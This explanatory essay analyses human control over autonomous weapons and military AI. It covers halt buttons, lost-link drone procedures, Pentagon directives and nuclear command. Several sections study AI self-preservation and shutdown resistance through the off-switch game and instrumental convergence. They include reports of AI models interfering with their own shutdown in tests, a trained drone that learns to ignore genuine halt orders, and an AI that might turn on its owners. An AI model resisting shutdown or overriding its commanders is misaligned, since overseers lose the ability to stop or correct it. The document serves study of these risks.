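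Even where the dilemma holds, it is a reason to automate, and a military can automate a system while keeping the ability to stop it. Requiring a person to approve every shot slows every engagement, but a halt button adds almost no delay until someone presses it. Suppose 100 missiles attack a fleet. If a person must approve each shot, 30 get through, and if the guns fire at once, five do. The navy that waits for approval is at a disadvantage against its rivals, but a navy whose guns fire at once and stop on command also lets only five through.

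A working halt button also benefits the country that has it. If the button reduced A's chance of losing control from 10% to 5% without slowing its weapons, A's chance of ruin would fall from 10.9% to about 6% if B refrained, and from 59.5% to about 57% if B automated. Rivalry therefore gives A no general reason to remove the button, although somebody has to watch the weapon and an enemy may attack the link that carries the order.

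The more serious problem is that a halt button may be of little use at high speed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) favours bringing AI into command and cyber operations and calls human oversight of key military decisions crucial, but it warns that the human in the loop could end up reflexively clicking "accept, accept, accept". Someone who approves everything without understanding it probably won't know when to press halt either. The Cipher Brief's interview *A Revolution in Artificial Intelligence* gives loss of communications as the other main reason, besides speed, for countries to pursue full autonomy. Both reasons apply when a human can't usefully intervene, and they don't require a weapon that would disobey a human who could.

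*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that the "AI race" may be more rhetoric than reality, and that companies selling AI tools may have exaggerated the threats that justify buying them. This is a good reason to distrust a supplier's account of what the enemy is building. But the pressure to compete remains, because leaders act on the threats they perceive.

In the example, the countries could escape the dilemma by agreeing not to automate, if each could check that the other was complying. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, suggest that each nation might even insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. But they also explain why checking would be hard. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors distinguished the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked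 the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Inspectors have no comparable instrument to show whether software will wait for a human.

### Wars that move too fast to stop

People can also lose control of a war even when every weapon would obey an order to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "flash war", named after the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and the stock market lost a trillion dollars in value within minutes. In a flash war, one country's system detects an attack that isn't happening and retaliates. The other country's system detects this real attack and strikes back. By the time officials work out that the first alarm was false, both countries have been attacked and have grounds for war.

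This argument is stronger than the four-premise one because it doesn't depend on anyone wanting an unstoppable system. It requires only that both countries automate retaliation and that the exchange ends before a person understands it. As evidence that governments might automate retaliation, Hendrycks and colleagues cite MonsterMind, a National Security Agency system revealed by a leak in 2014. The agency was developing it to automatically detect and block cyberattacks on American infrastructure, and the leak raised the possibility that it could later strike back without human involvement.

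With a system like MonsterMind, a government could avoid this problem by automating the block and leaving the counterattack to a person, who would have time to find out whether the alarm was false. Blocking and striking back are separate functions, and speed matters much more for blocking. This works less well when the enemy's first strike might destroy the government's means of striking back while the person is still deciding.

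Humans can also lose control gradually. Fujimoto and Benz apply the gradual disempowerment argument to armed forces. Military leaders repeatedly compare a human operator with an AI system that is faster and perhaps cheaper, and each time they reasonably choose the system. After many such choices, operations become too complex and opaque for people to oversee meaningfully. The halt button may still work, but nobody understands the operation well enough to say what pressing it would do. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy whom Hendrycks and colleagues quote, makes a similar prediction, that the American national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates".

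### Self-preservation as a means to other goals

Another argument is that the machine itself would resist shutdown. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost any system with goals would try to protect itself, even if nobody programmed it to. His example was a chess-playing robot, which he said "will resist being turned off" unless its designers took special precautions. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, explains that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on because it can't play while it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point about a robot that fetches coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off.

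The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea into what writers on AI call instrumental convergence. Some things, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, help with a wide range of goals, so agents with different goals are likely to pursue them. Colijn and Podar imagine a military system with orders to "defend at all costs". When the situation calms down, its commanders recall it, but the system treats the recall as contrary to its objective and keeps fighting.

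Changing the goal to "defend the bridge until recalled" would remove the weapon's incentive to disobey a recall it had received. But if its software scored only the time spent defending, it could score more by keeping the recall from reaching it, for instance by staying where the radio signal was weak. Definitions of the shutdown problem therefore cover interfering with a stop order as well as disobeying one.

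In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger expect that a hypothetical AI that improved itself until it far surpassed people would develop a drive towards militarisation, because almost any large goal would put it in conflict with rivals. They list its owners first among its potential enemies, since owners can switch it off. But they also argue that an AI that turned on its owners early would be at a disadvantage, because it would have to escape and improve itself at the same time, with more enemies and no human help. They therefore think the AI most likely to get ahead is one that cooperates fully with its owners, who would probably be a military.

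Turchin and Denkenberger thus agree with the sceptics that armed forces will have systems that obey them in the early stages. But unlike the sceptics, they think the AI could turn on its creators after helping them take over the world. If they are right, a commander could learn little from years of obedience about whether it would last. It is hard to see what evidence could settle the matter beforehand, so the argument is difficult to dismiss or to act on.

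The fullest reply is Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Thorstad points out that something can be useful for a goal without an agent pursuing it. Money would help him do many things he wants to do, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that AI will disempower humanity, one has to show that it would want power enough to sacrifice everything else for it, and he thinks the standard arguments don't show this.

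Thorstad also examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, a robot can end up in any one of ten states, one of which is being switched off. If its goals rank the states at random, being switched off comes first one time in ten, so nine times in ten the robot will prefer to stay on. The actual theorem covers networks of states and shows that if one choice leaves open at least the options that another does, allowing for relabelling, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second.

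Thorstad replies by imagining "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that a robot can enter but never leave. In the simplified version, if we replaced the single switched-off state with 100 states in which the robot only counts sheep, Dreamland would hold the robot's favourite state in 100 cases out of 109, and most robots would go there willingly. So either designers have an easy way to make robots harmless, or we can learn little about what a real robot would do by counting states. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second conclusion. He adds that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them.

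These objections are convincing against the claim that AI will probably seize power over humanity. They are less reassuring about a single weapon, which could ignore a halt order without seeking power over anyone. By Thorstad's reasoning, whether the weapon obeys depends on whether its training gave it other goals that outweigh finishing its mission.

Training meant to make a drone ignore the enemy's forged halt orders can also teach it to ignore genuine ones, without anyone noticing. Suppose a developer trains drone software on 1,010 simulated missions, each with one halt order, and gives it a point for each mission it completes. Of the halt orders, 1,000 are forged and ten are genuine. Software that always tells them apart completes 1,000 missions, because it halts for the ten genuine orders. Software that ignores every halt order completes all 1,010 and gets the higher score, so the training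 selects it.

So the weakest premise in the original argument could come true by accident. A developer who sees the problem can easily fix it by penalising every missed genuine order by more than the point it earns. But genuine orders make up only about 1% of the total, so a developer who looked only at the overall score might not notice the problem.

### The off-switch game

Some people have argued that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tests this with a simple model of a human and a robot. The robot can act without giving the human a chance to intervene, switch itself off, or tell the human what it proposes to do and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

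Suppose the robot is a drone that proposes to attack a truck. There is a 0.6 probability that the truck is carrying ammunition, in which case the attack is worth +40. There is a 0.4 probability that it is carrying civilians, in which case the attack is worth −50. Switching off is worth 0. If the drone acts at once, the expected value is:

0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × (−50) = 24 − 20 = 4

If it defers to a human who always knows what is in the truck, the human allows the good attack and vetoes the bad one:

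0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 = 24

Deferring is better by 20, the expected harm that the veto prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, if the human always chooses correctly, a robot of this kind never does better by disabling its off switch. It does strictly better by deferring whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

An enemy complicates the picture by forging vetoes. Let *q* be the probability that a forged veto stops the drone when the human would have allowed the attack. Deferring is then worth 24(1 − *q*), and it is still better than acting at once when:

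24(1 − *q*) > 4, or *q* < 5/6

An enemy would therefore have to block more than five in six of the good attacks before the drone did better by ignoring its commander. The result is the same if the enemy forges vetoes only when the truck isn't carrying civilians, because the human would veto the other attacks anyway. The paper also distinguishes between a human switching the robot off and a bolt of lightning doing so, because the robot can learn something about whether its action was a good idea only from the human's decision. Like the lightning, a forged veto doesn't reflect the human's judgment, but the robot can't distinguish it from a real one.

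If the drone needs explicit approval, jamming has the same effect as forgery, because a lost approval also prevents a good attack. If the drone treats silence as permission, jamming blocks the human's vetoes instead. At worst, every veto fails and the drone attacks every truck, which is worth 4, the same as acting at once.

Delay also makes deferring less valuable. If forged vetoes block half of the good attacks, deferring is worth 12. If there are no forgeries but 70% of the ammunition trucks drive away while the drone waits, it is worth 7.2. In either case, the drone should still wait for its commander. With both the forgeries and the delay, deferring is worth 24 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 3.6, and acting at once is slightly better. This is probably the best case for removing the human check, and it requires both interference and time pressure. It also assumes that the owner can't improve the check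 on who sent the veto, though doing so is usually the better response.

Commanders make mistakes. If the commander makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whatever the truck is carrying, deferring is worth 24 − 44*e*. This is better than acting at once if *e* is below 5/11, or about 45%, so even a fairly unreliable commander is worth consulting about this truck.

That tolerance depends on the drone's uncertainty. If the drone were certain that the truck was carrying ammunition, acting at once would be worth 40, and deferring to an officer who was wrong 5% of the time would be worth only 38. The drone would then have a reason to bypass the officer, even if its certainty were mistaken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give its passenger an off switch. A weapon whose software judged its commander equally unfit to switch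 it off would be dangerous.

The paper expresses this trade-off in a formula for a robot whose beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

Here Δ is the robot's incentive to defer. E[*π*′] is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of consulting a human whose decisions depend on the action's actual value, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it at random.

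Later work reaches similar conclusions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds that too much uncertainty makes the robot too inefficient to be useful. A military buyer would notice in the first exercise if a drone kept asking permission, but might not notice that a drone was too certain until it had overridden somebody. Ordinary testing could therefore push developers towards making drones too certain, which is the more dangerous error.

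The game assumes that the robot wants only what is best for the human, and that there is one decision and one human, who is at least roughly rational. It also assumes that the human's choice is the robot's only source of further information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot could learn more in other ways, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. In a war, there are many officers, who may disagree, and an enemy who watches how the weapon behaves and adapts. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* warns that a robot could have a faulty model of its owner's aims, which would also undermine the calculations above.

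The same calculations apply to a buyer choosing between a drone that consults its commander and one that doesn't, and the buyer's result doesn't depend on the drone's motives. On these numbers, a commander should choose the drone that consults unless interference and delay are both severe.

### From tests to weapons in service

In tests, some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown or exceeded the authority their supervisors gave them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Could We Switch Off a Dangerous AI?* and Fujimoto and Benz. Such behaviour can appear without anyone ordering it, which weakens the reply that no armed force would order an unstoppable weapon.

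The tests used general-purpose models in artificial settings, so they don't show that any weapon in service has refused an order to stop. To resist shutdown in Omohundro's sense, a system must be able to predict that someone will switch it off and have some way to prevent it. A Phalanx gun can shoot down missiles without either ability. Colijn and Podar argue that autonomous weapons could resist recall, but they support this with imagined scenarios rather than actual incidents.

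The difference between the tested models and military systems may shrink. Fujimoto and Benz report that defence contractors have partnered with leading AI companies, and they expect the most advanced models to become part of existing military tools. An armed force that used such a model to direct weapons would need its own tests of how the model responds to a genuine halt order mid-mission. It couldn't rely on results from civilian tasks alone, or on its commanders having asked for a system that obeys.

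## What a weapon does when its commander cannot reach it

Engineers call it "lost link" when an uncrewed system can no longer exchange messages with its operator, whether because of a hill, a broken antenna or an enemy jammer. A weapon in that state can't receive a halt order, so checking who sent an order doesn't help, and the weapon has to follow instructions somebody gave it beforehand.

Jamming gives armed forces a practical reason to let machines act alone, because a drone that needs its operator at every step becomes useless when the enemy cuts the link. But designers have other choices, and most of them leave less to the machine.

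### What designers can specify for a lost link

A ground station typically sends a drone a signal at regular intervals, and the drone's software starts a lost-link procedure if a set time passes without a valid one. If that time is two seconds, the drone might abandon its mission whenever it flies behind a building, but if it is ten minutes, the drone could spend that long carrying out an order its operator is trying to cancel.

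When a drone loses its control signal, its programmed procedure may have it return to base, loiter (circle while waiting for the signal to return), land, destroy itself, continue with its last order or choose new targets. An enemy with a jammer can trigger whichever response the designers picked, so the designers have to consider what the enemy would gain from it.

| Lost-link procedure | What the enemy gains by jamming | What else can go wrong |
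|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The attack doesn't happen, and the drone's path may give away the launch site | False navigation signals can lead the drone somewhere else |
| Loiter | The attack comes late, and a circling drone is easier to shoot down | Fuel runs low, so the drone needs a second instruction |
| Land | The attack doesn't happen, and the enemy may capture the drone | The drone may come down on a road or a crowd |
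| Self-destruct | The enemy destroys a drone for the price of a radio signal | Debris falls on whoever is below |
| Continue with the last order | Very little, unless the target has moved | The commander can't call off the attack |
| Choose new targets | A chance to draw the drone towards decoys or the wrong people | The drone may attack somebody whom no operator selected |

Designers can combine several responses to a lost signal. A surveillance drone might climb to regain contact, circle for fifteen minutes, and then fly home, or land at a prearranged field if it runs short of fuel.

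Returning to base may be less safe than it sounds, because it relies on the drone's navigation. In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170, a secret reconnaissance drone, largely intact. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the control link to trigger the drone's lost-link procedure, which was to fly home, and had then fed it false satellite positions until it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction.

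The choice between returning and continuing depends on how often a commander would want to cancel an attack. Suppose an army sends out 100 drones, each against a target that an operator has chosen, and the enemy jams 60 of them on the way. In five missions in 100, something happens after launch that would make the commander cancel, such as a bus stopping beside the target, so this applies to three of the 60 jammed drones. If jammed drones return, the enemy prevents 57 attacks that the commander would still want. If they continue, the enemy prevents none, but three drones make attacks that the commander would have cancelled.

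Continuing is then the better policy if an unwanted attack does less than 19 times (57 ÷ 3) as much harm as a proper attack does good. The number of jammed drones doesn't affect this threshold, because jamming only 20 would give 19 proper attacks and one unwanted one, which is the same ratio. An army attacking lone vehicles in open country might well accept those odds. It would have less reason to accept them in a town, where buses stop more often and an unwanted attack does more harm.

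Letting a drone choose new targets once it loses contact also lets the enemy decide when human control ends. A jamming crew could wait until the drone was over a town, or over its owner's own soldiers, before cutting the link. A commander who sends out a drone to choose its own targets from the start at least picks the time and place.

### Jamming and autonomy in Ukraine

The pilot of a first-person-view drone steers by live video from its camera, usually sent by radio. The radio link is often weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone drops behind trees and buildings and comes close to any jammer on the target vehicle. Watling and Reynolds (2025) estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* that between 60% and 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming was only one cause, and the failure rate varied with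 the part of the front and the pilot's skill.

Terminal guidance can get a drone through those last few hundred metres. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software on the drone tracks it and steers towards it even if the picture cuts out. Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reported that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. These figures don't come from a controlled trial, but even half that improvement would interest most armies.

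The pilot gives up fairly little control. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. Nobody can call it off during that time if the link is down, but a person has already chosen the target vehicle. Just Security describes a similar arrangement in earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition. It could pursue a selected target after losing its data connection, but operators mostly flew it themselves until the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, the drones could adjust their course and prioritise targets after losing the signal, though operators still selected the final groups of targets on their screens.

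Russia's V2U reportedly selects targets without an operator, and the Turkish Kargu-2 may have done so earlier. A 2021 United Nations report described the Kargu-2's use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection to its operators. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a person carries out its precision strikes. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because the wreckage may look the same whether an operator chose the target before the drone lost its link or the drone selected the target itself.

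Fibre-optic control keeps the pilot connected to the drone despite radio jamming. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre from a spool as it flies, and the picture and the pilot's commands travel through the fibre instead of by radio. Russian units began using these drones in 2024, and both armies had them in large numbers by 2025. Spools of 10 to 20 kilometres were common that year, and makers were testing spools of about 40. The pilot can watch the target until impact and turn the drone away at any point. But the spool adds weight that could have been explosives or battery, and the fibre can snag or break, leaving the drone without a link.

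Both armies adopted fibre because it got more drones to their targets, and any gain in human control was a side effect. Their choice is still good evidence against the claim that jamming leaves armies no choice but autonomy, because they bought fibre in quantity when it gave them an affordable way to keep the pilot connected. Fibre doesn't help much with raids beyond the length of the spool, or with swarms that have too few pilots.

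By September 2026 drones accounted for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). The estimate doesn't separate drones that a pilot flew to the end from drones that completed the attack on their own, so it is better evidence of the importance of drones than of their autonomy. The same article reports that on 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous systems across the American forces.

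### The lost-communications clause

Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. For those aboard unmanned platforms, the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons required designers to make sure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapon would not select and attack any target not "previously selected by an authorized human operator". If the operator had marked a tank before the link failed, the drone could still attack that tank, but it could not select and attack another.

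The 2023 directive, which replaced it, has no such clause. In the matching paragraph, the Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons from a special review by senior officials if they have no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous weapons.

The change probably matters less than it seems. A drone that starts hunting for new targets when its radio fails has an autonomous mode, so under the 2023 text senior officials would normally have to approve it before formal development and again before it entered service. The 2012 text also provided for senior approval of autonomous weapons outside its standard categories, so neither version completely ruled out such a drone. Both versions also have the rule about breaking off or getting further input, though the 2012 version limits only an attack's time, not its area. With the link down, a weapon that runs out of time can't get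 further input, so it has to break off.

Still, in 2012 engineers could read in one sentence what a drone must not do after losing contact, and now they have to work it out from the definitions and the review rules. Human Rights Watch judged that the 2023 directive revised the policy without radically changing it, which seems right on this point. The wording may change again. Just Security reported in July 2026 that a White House memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

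Neither version of the directive covers munitions that an operator guides by hand, and both list wire-guided munitions as an example. A fibre-optic drone that a pilot steers all the way to its target is therefore probably not covered. Mines aren't covered either, although they were the first widely used weapons that act without contact with their owners.

### Landmines and their time limits

Governments agreed on rules for weapons beyond their users' control as early as 1907. Hague Convention VIII, a treaty on naval mines, banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stopped controlling them. It also banned torpedoes that stayed dangerous after missing their target.

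The 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has more detailed rules for land. They are strictest for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. Each mine must be designed to self-destruct and, as a backup, to self-deactivate when a part it needs, such as a battery, runs out. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

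Out of 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may fail to destroy themselves in the first month, but only ten may still work after four months. If 1,000 do fail, the backup has to disable at least 990 of them, or 99%. A battery is a sensible backup because the mine can't work without it and it runs down without any signal from the owner. But a mine with a dead battery still contains explosive, so clearance teams have to treat it as dangerous.

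The protocol allows hand-laid anti-personnel mines to lack these features if they are inside a marked area that military personnel monitor, with fencing or some other means of keeping civilians out. So an army can rely on a timer in the weapon or on people watching it. The rules are looser for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need self-destruction or self-neutralisation only "to the extent feasible".

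More than 150 countries have gone further and banned anti-personnel mines under the 1997 Ottawa Convention, although several European states that border Russia have recently left it. Limiting how long a mine stays active shortens the danger, but either a farmer or a soldier can still set it off during that time.

### Weapons that nobody can recall

Militaries also accept many weapons that nobody can call back after firing. An ordinary artillery shell may fly for a minute or so and has no receiver. Many torpedoes run on their own, though a submarine can steer some of them through a trailing wire. Many missiles guide themselves after launch, and nuclear-armed ballistic missiles are the most serious case.

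Commanders control weapons they will be unable to reach by limiting beforehand when their forces fire, into what area and at what kind of target. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The Department of Defense counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker can detect only the selected targets when it switches on. A pilot might fire only when a hostile aircraft is alone in that part of the sky.

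The owner of a Harpy, an Israeli drone that dates from the early 1990s, relies more on the type of target. The Harpy detects and attacks radar transmitters, so its owner can choose the area to search without choosing the individual radar. It is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security. The enemy can try to escape by switching off its radars, but that may help the Harpy's owner almost as much as destroying them.

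The Pentagon's directive also distinguishes a group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, from a class of targets, such as a particular model of tank. An operator can select the formation as a group, but not the model. So a drone ordered to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley is an autonomous weapon, even if the valley is small.

### Wood's argument for limits set beforehand

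Nathan Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that limits of this kind can give people meaningful control even over weapons that nobody can guide or override after launch. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) replies to critics who demand direct human control over each attack. He calls this demand a ban in disguise because it would rule out many of the automatic defences that protect ships and vehicles from missiles, and could even exclude ordinary weapons that scatter several warheads over an area.

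Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks people must be in the policy loop but needn't be in the firing loop.

The simplest limits are physical. A weapon with a single grenade can't bring down a large building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. The commander can also choose the time and place of the attack and specify what the sensors must detect before the weapon fires.

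Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Its commander could keep it away from farmland, or send it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. Where tanks and bulldozers might both be present, the commander could add a camera and require all the sensors to agree. Tanks cause little vibration on soft ground, so the commander might switch off the vibration sensor there to keep it from blocking every attack.

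Requiring sensors to agree also makes a weapon miss more real targets. Suppose two sensors each mistake a bulldozer for a tank 10% of the time and recognise a real tank 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, a weapon that requires both to agree would attack 1% of bulldozers instead of 10%, but 81% of tanks instead of 90%. In Wood's example the errors wouldn't be independent, because a bulldozer is loud and heavy and would trigger the sound and vibration sensors together. The camera helps because it measures something other than sound or vibration.

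Wood also distinguishes control over a weapon from control over its effects. He imagines a thermostat that he can adjust only early in the morning. If he forgets that a colleague with a medical condition is visiting and leaves the room too cold for that colleague, he has been careless, but the thermostat was still under his control. He reasons the same way about a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The soldier is responsible for the risk to any civilians inside, but the grenade is under the soldier's control even if it harms them.

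The argument holds only if commanders act in good faith and understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it is likely to do. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning while in use, and he doesn't claim that armies should deploy every weapon that passes his test. He also worries that people who defer to the recommendations of decision-support software may stop making real choices, even if they approve every strike.

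### When conditions change after release

The most serious objection is that a commander can set sensible limits and then learn something new. In Wood's thermostat example, suppose the colleague turns up unexpectedly at noon. Wood can't warm the room, even though he wasn't careless in the morning. Similarly, a tank crew may try to surrender, a ceasefire may begin, or farmers may decide to harvest at night. A person with a working link could respond to any of these, but a limit set before launch covers only what somebody anticipated.

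The brigade in Just Security's example had this problem when the enemy tanks scattered before its drones arrived. According to Just Security, letting the drones hunt for the tanks one by one would arguably break the connection with the commander's original judgment. If the drones then attacked unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander would be responsible. That weakens one of the main arguments for Wood's position, that limits set beforehand make it clear who is responsible.

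Wood accepts that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, and replies that no weapon gives full control over outcomes. This is true, but a loitering drone may fly for an hour, while a bullet flies for only a second or two. Suppose there is a 1% chance each minute that something will make the commander want to cancel. The chance that this has happened is about 5% after five minutes, 18% after 20 minutes and 45% after an hour. The earlier comparison assumed a 5% chance, and continuing without a link was worthwhile if an unwanted attack did less than 19 times as much harm as a proper one did good. That threshold falls to about 4.5 at 20 minutes and about 1.2 at an hour, which few commanders could accept near civilians.

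Wood anticipates part of this, since he expects more extensive precautions as the time and distance between release and impact grow. His argument is therefore convincing for short flights against easily identified targets in places where little changes, but much less so for a weapon that searches a populated area for hours. How quickly the area changes matters as much as how long the weapon is in flight, so an hour over open sea may be safer than five minutes over a market.

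The limits can also fail. Wood assumes that a weapon instructed to deactivate itself after an hour will do so unless it malfunctions. The mine rules account for malfunctions by setting a maximum failure rate and requiring a backup that works differently. The Pentagon's directive sets no comparable figure for drones and leaves officials to establish thresholds for risk and reliability.

Wood's limits fix in advance when and where a weapon will stop, but they don't let a commander stop it while it is out of contact. A drone can have a time limit, a boundary and a list of permitted targets, and still obey a halt order whenever the link is working. Leaving out the receiver for halt orders is easiest to justify when the flight is too short for an order to arrive in time.

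## Nuclear command and the fear of an off switch the enemy could use

A land-based nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, so a president who learned that a launch was a mistake might have time to order the missile destroyed in flight. American missiles reportedly have no receiver for such an order, partly because the officers who ran them feared that an enemy would send it. No other weapon provides better evidence for the view that armed forces will choose not to have an off switch.

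Countries also have an unusually strong reason to keep their nuclear forces working after the commanders are dead. Strategists use the word "decapitation" for an attack that kills a country's leaders, or cuts them off, before they can order retaliation. If a country's missiles became useless once its leaders were gone, an enemy would have a reason to attempt decapitation.

### The always/never problem

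The political scientist Peter Feaver, in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), gave this difficulty its usual name, the always/never problem. Nuclear weapons must always work when someone with the authority orders their use, and must never work otherwise. These requirements conflict because a lock that stops a thief can also delay a crew with a genuine order. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), a history of American nuclear accidents, describes decades of argument between engineers who worried that a weapon might go off without a valid order and generals who worried that one might fail when needed.

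The best-known device for the "never" half is the permissive action link, a coded lock built into the weapon. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, the warhead won't arm until somebody enters the right code. In the 1960s the United States, which by then had about 20,000 nuclear weapons, began fitting these locks to those it kept overseas, where an intruder or a disloyal ally might have seized one. As late as 1990, Frankel noted, thousands of weapons on American naval vessels still had no such lock, and the Navy relied on procedures instead. Its reluctance is understandable, since a submarine that needed a code from Washington might be useless once Washington had been destroyed.

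Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, claimed that Strategic Air Command once set the unlock codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that a missing code could never delay a launch. The Air Force denied his claim.

Two-person rules require two people to act together before a weapon can be used or even handled. This guards against unauthorized use, but it can also make a crew less likely to carry out a genuine order. Suppose one launch officer in 1,000 would turn a key without orders, and one in 100 would freeze when a genuine order came. If officers act independently, requiring two of them cuts the chance of a rogue crew to one in a million but raises the chance that a crew fails to act from 1% to about 2%.

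The Air Force recovers the lost reliability by having more crews. Five launch centres share each squadron of Minuteman missiles, and votes from two of them can launch the missiles. On these numbers, the chance that fewer than two of the five crews would act is less than one in a million. A crew that sees a launch vote it knows is unauthorised can also send a command to inhibit it. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, the Air Force requires redundant safeguards in its nuclear software that make a launch far easier to inhibit than to enable. The Air Force also runs "Unauthorized Launch Studies", in which its own people look for ways around the safeguards.

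These measures reduce the risk but do not remove it. William Stevens, a former official at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, wrote in a history obtained by the National Security Archive (2022) that the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation "cannot be zero".

To ensure that its nuclear weapons would always launch when ordered, the United States mostly built backups. Fear of a decapitation strike led it to dig command bunkers at Raven Rock and Mount Weather, set up an airborne command post and have a military aide carry a case of launch codes near the president, according to NTI, which works to reduce nuclear risks. An aircraft can also launch the land-based missiles if the enemy destroys their control centres. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* counts 45 of those centres, controlling 400 missiles spread over 450 silos. To prevent a launch by attacking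 the controls, an enemy would have to destroy nearly all the centres and the aircraft.

Presidents have also delegated authority in advance. In the late 1950s Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack was under way and they couldn't reach the president. This made decapitation less attractive, but it increased the number of people who could start a nuclear war. Those commanders would also have to judge whether the president was really out of reach, when it might be hard to tell a broken telephone line from a destroyed capital.

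Blair explained in *Loose Cannons* (2020) that the American system is meant to carry out a president's order quickly, not to block it. The order goes to a military centre, normally the Pentagon war room, which adds the authentication and unlock codes and sends it directly to the crews of submarines, bombers and missiles. Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, receives the order at the same time as the crews, so its commander cannot review the final message first. Blair wrote for the Arms Control Association in 2018 that the procedure is meant to keep the decision with the president rather than the military, and to allow a response before the enemy's missiles arrive, which could be 15 minutes after a submarine fires them.

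This is consistent with the Air Force's preference for inhibiting launches, because the Air Force safeguards are meant to stop a launch that no president ordered. American nuclear command has many such safeguards, but it gives anyone other than the president few ways to halt a launch the president has ordered, however unwise.

### A threat that nobody can withdraw

A country with spare command posts may still not retaliate after a nuclear attack. Retaliating won't save a country that has already been destroyed, and its surviving leaders may decide not to kill millions more people. An enemy who expects them to hold back may risk an attack. A government could remove any doubt that it would retaliate by arranging beforehand for retaliation that nobody could call off.

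Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, took this idea to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a "doomsday machine", a device deep underground that could destroy all human life. A computer would connect it to sensors across the United States and set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. The machine would be frightening, hard to attack, possibly cheap, and almost certain to go off as threatened.

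Kahn described the doomsday machine in order to reject it. He thought a deterrent also had to be controllable, and that anyone judging one had to ask what would happen if it failed. If this machine failed, it would kill too many people, and nobody would have a chance to intervene. He reported that almost everyone he discussed it with also rejected it, except some scientists and engineers who cared only about making deterrence as effective as possible.

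To illustrate his reasoning, suppose that an enemy who doubts a country's resolve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking it each year, and that a doomsday machine would cut this to 1 in 10,000. The machine makes disaster less likely only if it adds less than 9 in 10,000 to the yearly risk of an accidental war, or about one mistake in 1,100 years, which no engineer could establish by testing. And if the end of humanity is ten times as bad as the war the machine is meant to prevent, the machine is no improvement even if it never malfunctions, because 10 × 1/10,000 equals 1/1,000.

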